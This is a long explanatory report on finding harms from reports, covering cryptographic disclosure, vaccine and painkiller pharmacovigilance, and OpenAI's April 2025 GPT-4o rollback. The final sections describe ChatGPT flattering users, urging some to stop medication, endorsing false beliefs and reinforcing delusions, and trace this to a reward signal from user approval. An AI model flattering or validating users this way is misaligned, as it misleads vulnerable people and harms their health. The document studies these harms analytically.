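Keeping the attack methods secret probably protects the public in this case. Unlike the PHP fix, the post-quantum standards predate the discoveries, so governments can tell everyone to adopt them without revealing how the attacks work. It would be much harder to defend hiding the fact that the weaknesses exist, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later if they find a way to break the encryption. Each month of delay exposes more messages.

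Partial secrecy also caused problems. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December three US government bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but that one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, cites experts who said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Without the names of the algorithms, companies could not tell which systems to replace first, and outside cryptographers could not check the claim that there was no immediate danger.

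### Pausing the research itself

The NSA reportedly sought more than secrecy when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times story recounted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results.

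The joint statement announced no pause, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a later Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Reuters' sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work and a first look at significant findings.

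The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers may need to delay publication while others prepare defences, but objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would leave defenders knowing less without stopping their adversaries. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their statement, even though both had reportedly paused their own work.

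The risk of theft is a serious reply to Goldwasser, because nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been worked out. This reply is most persuasive for the older algorithms, since the government already has enough evidence to tell people to abandon them, and finding better ways to break them would add little to the defence. Research on the post-quantum replacements is more valuable, because finding a weakness now could prevent a second migration. A pause on all cryptography research would stop that work too.

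The proposal to give the NSA a first look creates another problem, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In this case it pressed people to replace the weak cryptography quickly. But it might prefer to leave a weakness found later unfixed so that it could exploit it, and an embargo without a deadline would let it do so.

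## Two medicines: how drug regulators find harm in reports

The people who found the PHP flaws could prove them by repeating the attack. A doctor whose patient has a heart attack while taking a painkiller cannot prove the drug was the cause this way. Many people who never took the drug also have heart attacks, and giving it to the patient again would be dangerous. Drug regulators therefore gather reports of many such cases and look for a pattern.

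Drug regulators began to look for harm in reports systematically after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took in the late 1950s and early 1960s and that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. According to CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft report from an international council of medical organisations, the disaster exposed serious weaknesses in how countries monitored drugs. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded in 1968 with a programme through which countries share reports of individual cases. Such reports exposed a dangerous vaccine in 1999, within a year of its launch, but did little to expose a dangerous painkiller that stayed on sale for five years.

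### Fifteen infants

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s it killed about 20 children a year in the United States and about 600,000 worldwide. On 31 August 1998 American regulators licensed Wyeth's RotaShield, the first vaccine against it.

In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage that occurs when one part of the bowel slides inside the next, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control group. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but the package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the committee that advises the government on vaccines asked for monitoring after launch. According to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a search term for the condition was also added to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers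 for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Between December 1998 and early June 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield. It had received four after all other vaccines in the previous eight years. By 7 July, the RotaShield reports had risen to 15. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, describes how staff telephoned doctors and parents for details. Twelve of the 15 infants had become ill within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery, and one of those eight lost 18 centimetres of bowel. All 15 recovered.

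It was not obvious that 15 cases were too many. Hospital records from New York showed that about 51 in every 100,000 infants developed intussusception each year before the vaccine existed. Wyeth estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses by 1 June, so chance alone would produce this many cases in the week after a dose:

expected cases = 1,500,000 × (7 ÷ 365) × (51 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 15

Only 11 of the reported cases fitted the same description, fewer than expected. But doctors never report every case, and if they had reported half, the true number would have been 22. The cases also bunched in the first week after a dose, which was suspicious because illnesses unrelated to the vaccine should have been spread over several weeks. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine given last week than one given two months ago.

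CDC turned to two sources that did not depend on anyone's suspicions. The health insurer and hospital group Kaiser Permanente searched its Northern California records, and Minnesota's health department looked for every infant admitted to hospital with the condition.

| Source | Doses | Cases in vaccinated infants | Rate in the week after a dose, per 100,000 infant-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, Northern California | 16,627 given | 3 of 9 | 314 |
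| Minnesota | 62,916 distributed | 5 of 18 | 292 |

Both rates were about six times the New York figure, but they were based on very few infants. Kaiser had one case within a week of vaccination. It estimated a relative risk of 5.7, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 50, so the data were compatible with no effect or with a fiftyfold increase in risk.

On 16 July 1999 CDC nevertheless recommended that doctors postpone the vaccine until November. Its three sources were consistent, though none was conclusive. Waiting also carried little risk, because in most of the country the next rotavirus season was at least four months away. Wyeth stopped distributing the vaccine.

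Larger studies soon confirmed the danger. The CDC's 2004 review, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, reports that researchers in 19 states compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. The risk was 37 times higher between three and seven days after the first dose. In a second study, of 463,277 children, it was 30 times higher. The vaccine caused about one case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October, and the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation.

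By the end of the year VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, and CDC had confirmed 98 of them. Many of the infants must have been ill before the July announcement, but most of these reports arrived after it, so CDC had acted on evidence from a small fraction of the cases.

Whether withdrawing RotaShield was right depends on how many children rotavirus killed in a given country. An extra risk of one in 10,000 is hard to accept where the virus kills 20 children a year, but it might have been worth taking where the virus killed far more. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials large enough to rule out a risk as high as RotaShield's. Monitoring after launch then found a smaller risk in some countries, of one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to the literature review *Childhood Intussusception*.

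### What happens to a report

Usually only manufacturers have to report, but American law also requires health workers to report certain events after vaccination.

Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, explain that a company must prepare a report once it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. The company must add any other relevant information it has, and it asks the reporter for missing details.

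Staff then code the report by translating each description into a standard term from MedDRA, a shared medical dictionary. One doctor may write "heart attack" and another "MI", and using the same term for both lets a computer count similar cases together. Staff also keep the reporter's own account, because it often contains details that no code captures, such as the order in which symptoms appeared.

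Reports on most medicines go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Ball and Dal Pan, both of the FDA, wrote in 2022 that it receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality Assessment* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 1,484,350 cases in the FAERS data for 2024. The WHO programme's own database, VigiBase, had collected more than nine million reports from over 100 countries by 2010.

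No one could read all of these reports closely. In its best practices for staff, the FDA (2024) tells reviewers to screen new reports every week during a novel drug's first three years on the market. For older drugs, reviewers look each week only at reports of events that already worry them, and they run a statistical search of all the reports at least once a year.

### Events reported out of proportion

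The statistical search looks for events that make up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Reports naming the event | Reports naming only other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 199,000 | 200,000 |

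PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (20/500) / (1,000/200,000) = 4% / 0.5% = 8

The event is eight times as prominent among reports on this drug as among reports on the others. It does not follow that the drug makes the event eight times as likely, because the calculation never uses the number of people who took anything. Suppose that one million people took this drug and 50 million took the others:

| | People taking it | Reports of the event per million people | Reports of any kind per million people |
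|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | 1 million | 20 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 50 million | 20 | 4,000 |

People taking the drug report the event exactly as often as everyone else. The PRR is 8 only because they report so little of anything else, perhaps because the drug has unusually few other side effects. Conversely, if a drug prompts many reports of nausea, those reports can lower its PRR for liver damage and obscure a real danger.

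The PRR is also unreliable when a drug has few reports. If a new drug has ten reports and one of them names the event, its PRR is 20 because of a single patient. Statisticians have developed methods that pull such ratios back towards 1 until more reports accumulate. One of these produces a score called EB05, a deliberately low estimate of how far the reports exceed the expected number. Analysts often treat a score of 2 or more as a signal.

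The FDA treats the results as hypotheses to investigate. It warns reviewers that a drug with no excess of reports may still be harmful. It suggests a lower threshold for serious events and for drugs whose safety is less well known.

To better gauge a drug's risk, reviewers can divide the number of reports by the number of prescriptions filled. The FDA calls the result a reporting ratio and says it is not an incidence rate. Many cases go unreported, and the number of prescriptions is an estimate from commercial data, since the United States has no complete national record of who takes which medicine.

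### Deciding whether the drug was responsible

After a signal appears, reviewers go back to the individual cases. They write a case definition, which lists the symptoms and test results that count, and remove reports that don't meet it. For each remaining patient, they consider the timing, whether similar drugs cause the same harm, whether the body's chemistry could explain it, how good the information is, and what else might have caused the illness.

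The most persuasive evidence is often a positive rechallenge, in which the problem disappears when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient starts again. According to the FDA, one well-documented case can be enough to establish a cause if it involves a positive rechallenge or a rare illness that drugs usually cause. Ha and colleagues found a positive rechallenge in only 6,228 of the cases from 2024, or 0.4 per cent.

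Many assessors use a WHO scale that runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with two further categories for cases that lack information. Ha and colleagues had three experts apply it to 337 pairings of a drug with an event:

| Verdict | Pairings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 1.5% |
| Probable | 87 | 25.8% |
| Possible | 39 | 11.6% |
| Unlikely | 205 | 60.8% |
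| Impossible to assess | 1 | 0.3% |

These shares do not describe FAERS as a whole. Ha and colleagues chose cases with exact dates for every drug, which makes them easier to judge than most. Each case involved several drugs, perhaps only one of which caused the harm. The researchers also had to add cases with a rechallenge because their original sample contained no "certain" pairings. Even with good records, the experts disagreed too much in a first trial run and had to discuss how to interpret the criteria before continuing.

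### From a new warning to withdrawal

If the evidence holds up, the FDA usually starts by having the manufacturer change the drug's label, which tells doctors about its risks. It can also warn the public directly, sometimes while it is still investigating. It can order the company to run a new study, or require a programme to control the risk as a condition of keeping the drug on sale. Dal Pan says in the FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* that the agency rarely asks a company to withdraw a drug. Reviewers who find too little evidence for any of these steps can monitor the event closely.

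Regulators often use the milder measures. According to an FDA presentation, about 32 per cent of 222 novel drugs that the agency approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind), a safety announcement or a withdrawal for safety reasons.

### A painkiller and ordinary heart attacks

Merck began selling rofecoxib in 1999 under the name Vioxx, mainly for arthritis and acute pain. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

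The first strong evidence of danger came from the VIGOR trial, whose results reached the FDA in June 2000. It compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. The review *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks among 4,047 patients on rofecoxib and four among 4,029 on naproxen. No group in the trial took a placebo, so the difference could mean either that rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or that naproxen was preventing them. The second explanation prevailed at first. Rofecoxib's label did not carry a warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002.

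The trial that ended the argument tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, randomly assigning 2,586 people to the drug or a placebo. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports that 46 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other event involving a blood clot, compared with 26 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11, and the difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. The trial's safety monitoring board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew the drug.

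No doctor could have noticed this from their own patients. The trial recorded 1.50 events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drug would have seen about one event every three years instead of one every six. The patients were often elderly, so a heart attack would not have been surprising.

| | RotaShield | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Bowel obstruction in infants | Heart attacks and strokes |
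| Relative risk | 37, three to seven days after the first dose | 1.92 over the whole trial |
| Share of cases among users that the product caused | 97% in those days | 48% |
| Extra cases | 1 per 5,000 to 11,000 infants | 1 per 140 patients a year |
| Time on sale before doctors stopped using it | 10½ months | More than 5 years |

The third row follows from the relative risk, because the share of cases that a product causes is roughly 1 − 1/relative risk. When an infant developed the obstruction a few days after a first dose, the vaccine had almost certainly caused it. When a patient on rofecoxib had a heart attack, the chance that the drug had caused it was about even. Rofecoxib's harm was harder to detect, even though the drug did extra harm to a far larger share of the people who took it.

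Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They applied the excess in the trial, 16 events per 1,000 patients, to all 80 million users. The figure is probably too high, since many people must have taken the drug for a few weeks while trial participants took it for up to three years, but even a tenth of it, 130,000 events, would be a disaster.

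### What the reports missed

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) examined when the reports in VigiBase could have revealed rofecoxib's heart attack risk. The first report of an acute heart attack in a patient taking rofecoxib entered the database in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's launch. The EB05 score crossed the threshold of 2 in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market.

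Reports increased sharply after the withdrawal. VigiBase eventually held 2,422, and 93 per cent described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but that nobody reported until afterwards. The EB05 score rose from 2.9 to 48.3 in the two years after people stopped taking the drug. Patadia and colleagues attribute the rise to publicity, and they wonder whether lawyers seeking clients also encouraged people to report.

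Their search may make the system look worse than it was. They counted only reports coded with one of three terms, including "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", which many reporters would have used. A broader search might have found earlier reports, but it seems very unlikely to have found enough to match the trials, because doctors had little reason to suspect the drug.

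Doctors don't report most harms, even when they might suspect a drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 per cent of serious adverse drug reactions go unreported. For RotaShield, CDC estimated that only about 50 per cent went unreported, after much publicity. Because reporting rates vary this much, nobody can work out the number of cases by simply multiplying the number of reports by ten.

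Low reporting does not always hide a signal. The effect depends on which reports are missing, as the earlier example of a drug with a PRR of 8 shows if the reports on other drugs stay the same:

| What happens | Reports of the event | All reports on the drug | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 500 | 8 |
| People send in half as many reports of every kind | 10 | 250 | 8 |
| Doctors blame the drug in only 2 of the 20 cases | 2 | 482 | 0.8 |
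| News coverage triples reports of the event | 60 | 540 | 22 |
| Staff find that 5 of the 20 reports are duplicates | 15 | 495 | 6 |

Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio if it affects all reports equally. The third row is closer to what happened with rofecoxib, where doctors saw the heart attacks but had no reason to connect them with a painkiller. In that case, the event looks slightly less common than usual among reports on the drug, so a reviewer would pass over it.

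Duplicates arise because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same illness. They matter most when numbers are small. CDC could deal with them easily in 1999, when its staff had only 15 cases to check by telephone. FAERS receives about two million reports a year, so the FDA has been developing software to compare both the coded fields and the written accounts.

### Searching health records instead

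Hospitals record heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug. If researchers can link those records to prescriptions, they know how many people took the drug, for how long, and how many comparable people did not take it. A database of reports lacks these facts. Regulators call this method active surveillance because they look for cases instead of waiting for reports.

The FDA created its version, the Sentinel System, in 2008, after rofecoxib prompted a long debate about how to monitor medicines. It draws on insurance claims and electronic health records, which insurers and other partners make available through a shared network. Sentinel covered 178 million people in 2016 and, by Dal Pan's account, now has data on more than 300 million. FDA staff can use it to compare people on different drugs, adjusting for age and illness. They have also begun using it to look for harms that nobody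 has yet suspected.

Several groups of researchers have tested whether such records could have revealed rofecoxib's risk sooner. Patadia and colleagues searched databases covering 30 million people in four European countries and found a strong signal by the third quarter of 2000, four years before the signal in VigiBase. The estimated relative risk was 4.5 then and later settled at around 2, close to the figure from the bowel trial. The early estimate was probably inflated, because the method didn't correct for differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who didn't, and the first patients to receive a new painkiller may have been sicker than the rest. Patadia and colleagues add that a regulator would have needed another six to twelve months to get the data.

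Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two methods on British family doctors' records. The first compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 users who had not. The risk was 18 per cent higher with current use than with past use, a difference that became statistically clear after three years of sales. The second method compared each affected patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months, which cancels out fixed differences between patients, such as sex or inherited risk. With this method, the increase in risk was 83 per cent and became statistically clear after two years.

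That second result needs some caution because rofecoxib was a new drug with growing sales. A patient was more likely to be taking it in any given month than a year earlier, even if the drug was harmless. In the comparison, this growth could look like an effect of the drug, especially in the first two years. The slower method is less prone to this problem because it matched patients with others at the same date.

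A third study might have changed the argument about VIGOR had it appeared sooner. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) used Kaiser's Californian records and found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among people who had taken painkillers of this type. Rofecoxib carried 1.59 times the risk of celecoxib, its main rival, and 3.58 times at high doses. The study also found that naproxen did not protect the heart, contradicting the favoured explanation for the VIGOR result. The records covered 1999 to 2001, so the data existed almost three years before rofecoxib was withdrawn, but the study was published only afterwards.

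Finding the signal was therefore only part of the problem. In 2000, the FDA had a randomised trial showing more heart attacks, but experts explained the result away. Health records would have helped most by testing that explanation quickly.

Records also miss some harms. They contain only what leads to medical care, so they capture heart attacks well but low mood or a lost sense of taste poorly. They can also cover too few people to reveal a rare harm. Kaiser's 1999 search covered more than 16,000 doses of RotaShield, too few to distinguish a dangerous vaccine from a harmless one, while VAERS could receive reports about any of the 1.5 million doses given across the country. Ball and Dal Pan expect individual reports to remain important as an early warning, particularly of rare events.

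### When spontaneous reports work

According to CDC, reporting succeeded with RotaShield because a distinctive illness followed soon after vaccination and occurred about once in 10,000 doses. Doctors rarely saw the illness, so they wondered about its cause. The short gap between vaccination and illness made the vaccine an obvious possible explanation, and parents and clinics knew exactly when the infant had received it.

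A harm has to be frequent enough for several people to notice it. Oral polio vaccine, which the United States no longer uses, paralysed about one person for every 750,000 to 1.2 million doses. At that rate, the RotaShield doses given by June 1999 would have produced one or two cases, probably in different states and under different doctors. Reports can still expose a harm this rare, but regulators must either wait for many more doses or recognise something extraordinary in a single case.

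A long delay between taking a drug and the harm appearing makes a report much less likely, unless the harm is remarkable. Thalidomide's victims were born months after their mothers took the drug, but their injuries were so unusual that doctors looked for a cause. The CDC lists conditions that develop slowly or without a clear beginning among the hardest to investigate. By the time such an illness is recognisable, the patient may have taken several other medicines or forgotten the one that caused it.

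Reports also need people who can follow them up. CDC knew roughly how many infants had received the vaccine and how often the illness occurred without it, and within weeks it had figures from Kaiser and Minnesota. The 15 reports alone were fewer than expected by chance, and would have given CDC little reason to stop a vaccine against a disease that hospitalized 50,000 American children a year.

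## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: finding a chatbot's harms in user reports

American doctors gave infants the RotaShield vaccine for more than ten months before CDC told them to stop. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update within about five days of starting its release, partly because users were complaining in public. Nobody had built a reporting system for those complaints. They were effective because the fault was sudden, seemed to affect everybody and was easy to show in a screenshot, but many of the harms people now fear from chatbots are slower and harder to see.

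### From release to withdrawal

ChatGPT at that time ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had launched in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted examples online. Dai and colleagues recount in their paper on aggregated reporting that ChatGPT had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and had agreed with believers in a flat Earth.

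OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement OpenAI published at the time.

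The software developer Simon Willison had criticised that statement as thin. In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) was much happier with the longer account that followed three days later, and compared it to the report a good engineering team writes after an outage.

It is hard to tell how much the public complaints contributed. OpenAI lists user feedback among the things it was monitoring, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that AI experts and former executives were also worried. Dai and colleagues call the users' posts essential, which seems likely because OpenAI's own tests had found no reason to stop the release.

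### What the tests missed

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

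The company had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard sets of test prompts | Generally good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Aimed mostly at malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | The group seemed to like it |
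| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off |

The A/B test was badly suited to this problem because it measured whether people liked the new version. They did, probably for the same reason that the thumbs-up signal had skewed the training. A few testers were uneasy, but OpenAI relied on the good numbers and released the update, which it has since called the wrong decision.

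OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when nobody can measure them precisely. These changes should make another flattering update less likely. They help less with problems nobody has anticipated, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would still discover some of those only after release.

### Complaints that spread

In April 2025, people described on social media what had happened to them, and likes and reposts brought similar complaints together until they were hard to ignore. Dai and colleagues regard this as a crude form of aggregation, and they think OpenAI was lucky that the fault suited this method. Anyone could produce an example of flattery in a minute, and many of the examples were funny or shocking.

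User reports are much less likely to reveal a fault that affects few people. Suppose one in every 10,000 affected users posts about a problem. If the problem affects all 500 million users, there will be 50,000 posts. If it affects one user in 10,000, 50,000 people will have the problem but only five will post about it, and probably nobody will connect their posts.

Something similar seems to have happened with a more serious problem. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Much of this had begun before the April update, so restoring the previous version could not have fixed it. National magazines reported the stories, but as accounts of individual misfortune, and they prompted no comparable rollback. Dai and colleagues suggest that Reddit aggregated reports less effectively than Twitter.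 They also accept the simpler explanation that OpenAI had no quick fix for delusions, and both explanations may be true.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji, Recht and Chen first published their alternative in 2025 and revised it in June 2026. They call it aggregated individual reporting, and it has three parts:

1. People who use a particular AI system, or are affected by it, report specific experiences that they think were harmful.
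2. An administrator combines the reports over time to find out how the system behaves.
3. Certain results lead to action, such as restoring an earlier version.

Dai and colleagues found the second and third parts missing from the flaw-disclosure proposal of March 2025. They illustrate the difference with an American agency that collects complaints about banks. Unlike VAERS, which exists to reveal patterns, the agency passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from the database.

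The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider. In one trial, a hospital collected doctors' comments on an AI tool that writes notes of their appointments. The comments suggested that the tool tended to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The hospital could warn its doctors and press the supplier to fix the tool, but couldn't change it itself. A developer could change the tool at once, but could also ignore the reports or define the system so narrowly that awkward reports did not count.

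Dai and colleagues imagine OpenAI collecting ChatGPT transcripts with users' comments and restoring an earlier version if the reports revealed dangerous sycophancy. OpenAI did roughly this in April 2025 without a formal scheme. A formal scheme would matter more for the delusions, because relatives could report them and someone would be responsible for noticing similarities between the reports.

Most people may never hear of the proposed scheme or bother to use it, and organised groups could flood it with false reports, as they do with online reviews. Dai and colleagues admit both problems and argue that only a real system will show how serious they are. They found no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

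### A test that runs as reports arrive

An administrator who checks the reports every day will sooner or later see an alarming pattern by chance. The companion paper, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offers a statistical test that allows for this. It looks for groups of people who make up a larger share of the reports than of the users:

group's share of reports > β × group's share of users

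The administrator chooses β, the degree of over-representation that would cause concern. One version of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose that teenagers are 10 per cent of a chatbot's users, and the administrator sets β at 2 to find out whether they account for more than 20 per cent of reports about delusions. The administrator starts with an imaginary dollar. Each report from a teenager multiplies the money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If teenagers send exactly 20 per cent of the reports, the bet is fair:

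0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

The chance of ever turning one dollar into 290 through fair bets is at most 1 in 290, however long the betting continues. An administrator who watches 29 groups and raises an alarm when any group's money reaches $290 therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. If teenagers send 40 per cent of the reports, their group's money grows by about 11 per cent per report and reaches $290 after roughly 56 reports. This example keeps the stakes fixed for simplicity, but the published method adjusts them as reports come in.

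Dai and colleagues tried the test on reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later studies established that the vaccines raised the risk mainly in young men. The betting test would have flagged two groups on these dates in 2021:

| β | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |
| 2.5 | 69 reports, 28 March | 259 reports, 11 May |
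| 3 | 80 reports, 5 April | 302 reports, 15 May |

The report counts include everyone in the database with myocarditis, not just the group being tested. Two other versions of the test flagged the young men after 34 to 111 reports. Boys were flagged later, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which illness to look for. In early 2021, someone would first have had to notice the illness, as doctors did through individual cases.

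A group may also be over-represented because its members complain more readily. If the group reports its harms at most *b* times as readily as the average user, then:

group's risk ÷ average risk ≥ β ÷ *b*

If a group files 1.75 times its expected share of reports and is at most 1.25 times as likely as usual to report a harm, its risk must be at least 1.4 times the average. But nobody can determine *b* from the reports alone.

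To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated complaints from people whose mortgage applications three large American lenders refused in 2019. They knew which applicants had healthy finances, and therefore the most reason to object. The betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average with β at 1.2, and about 4,600 to 16,400 with β at 1.8. It flagged groups sooner when applicants with the worst finances complained most, but unfair treatment was less common in those groups. With β at 1.8, their risk averaged 1.76 times the norm, compared with 1.98 times when applicants with healthy finances complained most.

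For a chatbot, the test also cannot show whether the chatbot is responsible, only which users suffer most. Men account for about 70 per cent of suicides worldwide. If they were half of a chatbot's users, they would be over-represented among reported suicides by a factor of 1.4 even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Dai and colleagues could largely ignore this problem because myocarditis is much rarer than suicide. They expected no more than about two cases per million doses if the vaccine had no effect.

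### What Reddit recorded

Researchers can also apply such tests to existing posts. For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from the three years starting in December 2022. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then looked for topics whose share of posts changed after a new model came out.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to increase around the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. A monitor that raised an alarm when a topic grew well beyond its past level would have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, about six months before the April update made the model's personality a public issue. This early growth also suggests that users were already becoming attached to the previous version, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew the update.

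The rise doesn't prove that GPT-4o caused the attachment. OpenAI released other features in the same period, and Reddit's users are younger, more male and more educated than the general population. People also post about what seems new or moving to them. Posts about programming with ChatGPT declined over the three years, presumably because using it that way had become ordinary, and the same bias could make emotional topics look more common than they are.

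An alarm in October 2024 would not have established that anything was wrong, either. About 20 per cent of the posts on therapy described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8 per cent of all posts. Someone at OpenAI would have had to read the posts and decide whether people were getting help or becoming dependent, and some were probably doing both.

### Evidence on psychiatric harm

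Two reviews published in 2026 cover chatbots and mental illness. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 71 news articles about 36 separate cases in which someone suffered a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. Of the 61 articles with a classifiable outcome, 35 concerned a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. These figures count articles, so a death covered by several newspapers is counted several times.

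The evidence behind the articles was thin. Thirty-four of the 61 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on the family's testimony, seven on a lawsuit or complaint, and one on police or medical documents. More than half of the 71 articles did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four explicitly discussed another explanation for what had happened. Many of the articles featured lawsuits, which helps to explain why deaths dominate the coverage. Deaths are more likely than less serious harms to lead to lawsuits, which give journalists documents to quote.

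Drug regulators would consider these poor-quality case reports. They are good enough to justify an investigation, and the chat logs are in one respect better than anything a doctor could send the FDA about a pill, because they record what the product did. The reports cannot show how often such cases occur, and Chung and colleagues stress that they had no figure for the number of users.

The second review covers research instead of news. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) included 119 articles, seven of which dealt with "AI psychosis", meaning delusions that a chatbot may have caused or strengthened. Six of the seven were theoretical. The other simulated users who expressed increasingly delusional thoughts, and found that chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, especially when the user only hinted at them. Because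 the users were simulated, the study could not measure how the replies would affect a patient.

Emotional dependence has been studied more, in 36 articles, but most of them compare people at a single moment. They find that heavy users are often lonely, anxious or depressed, which could mean that chatbots make people unhappy or that unhappy people turn to chatbots. In a study that followed 3,843 adolescents over time, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on a chatbot, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. In an experiment with 981 people, the type of use the researchers assigned made no significant difference, while people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. Both results suggest that much of the link exists because distressed people use chatbots more. They don't rule out serious harm to a small number of vulnerable people, which studies of this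 size would probably miss.

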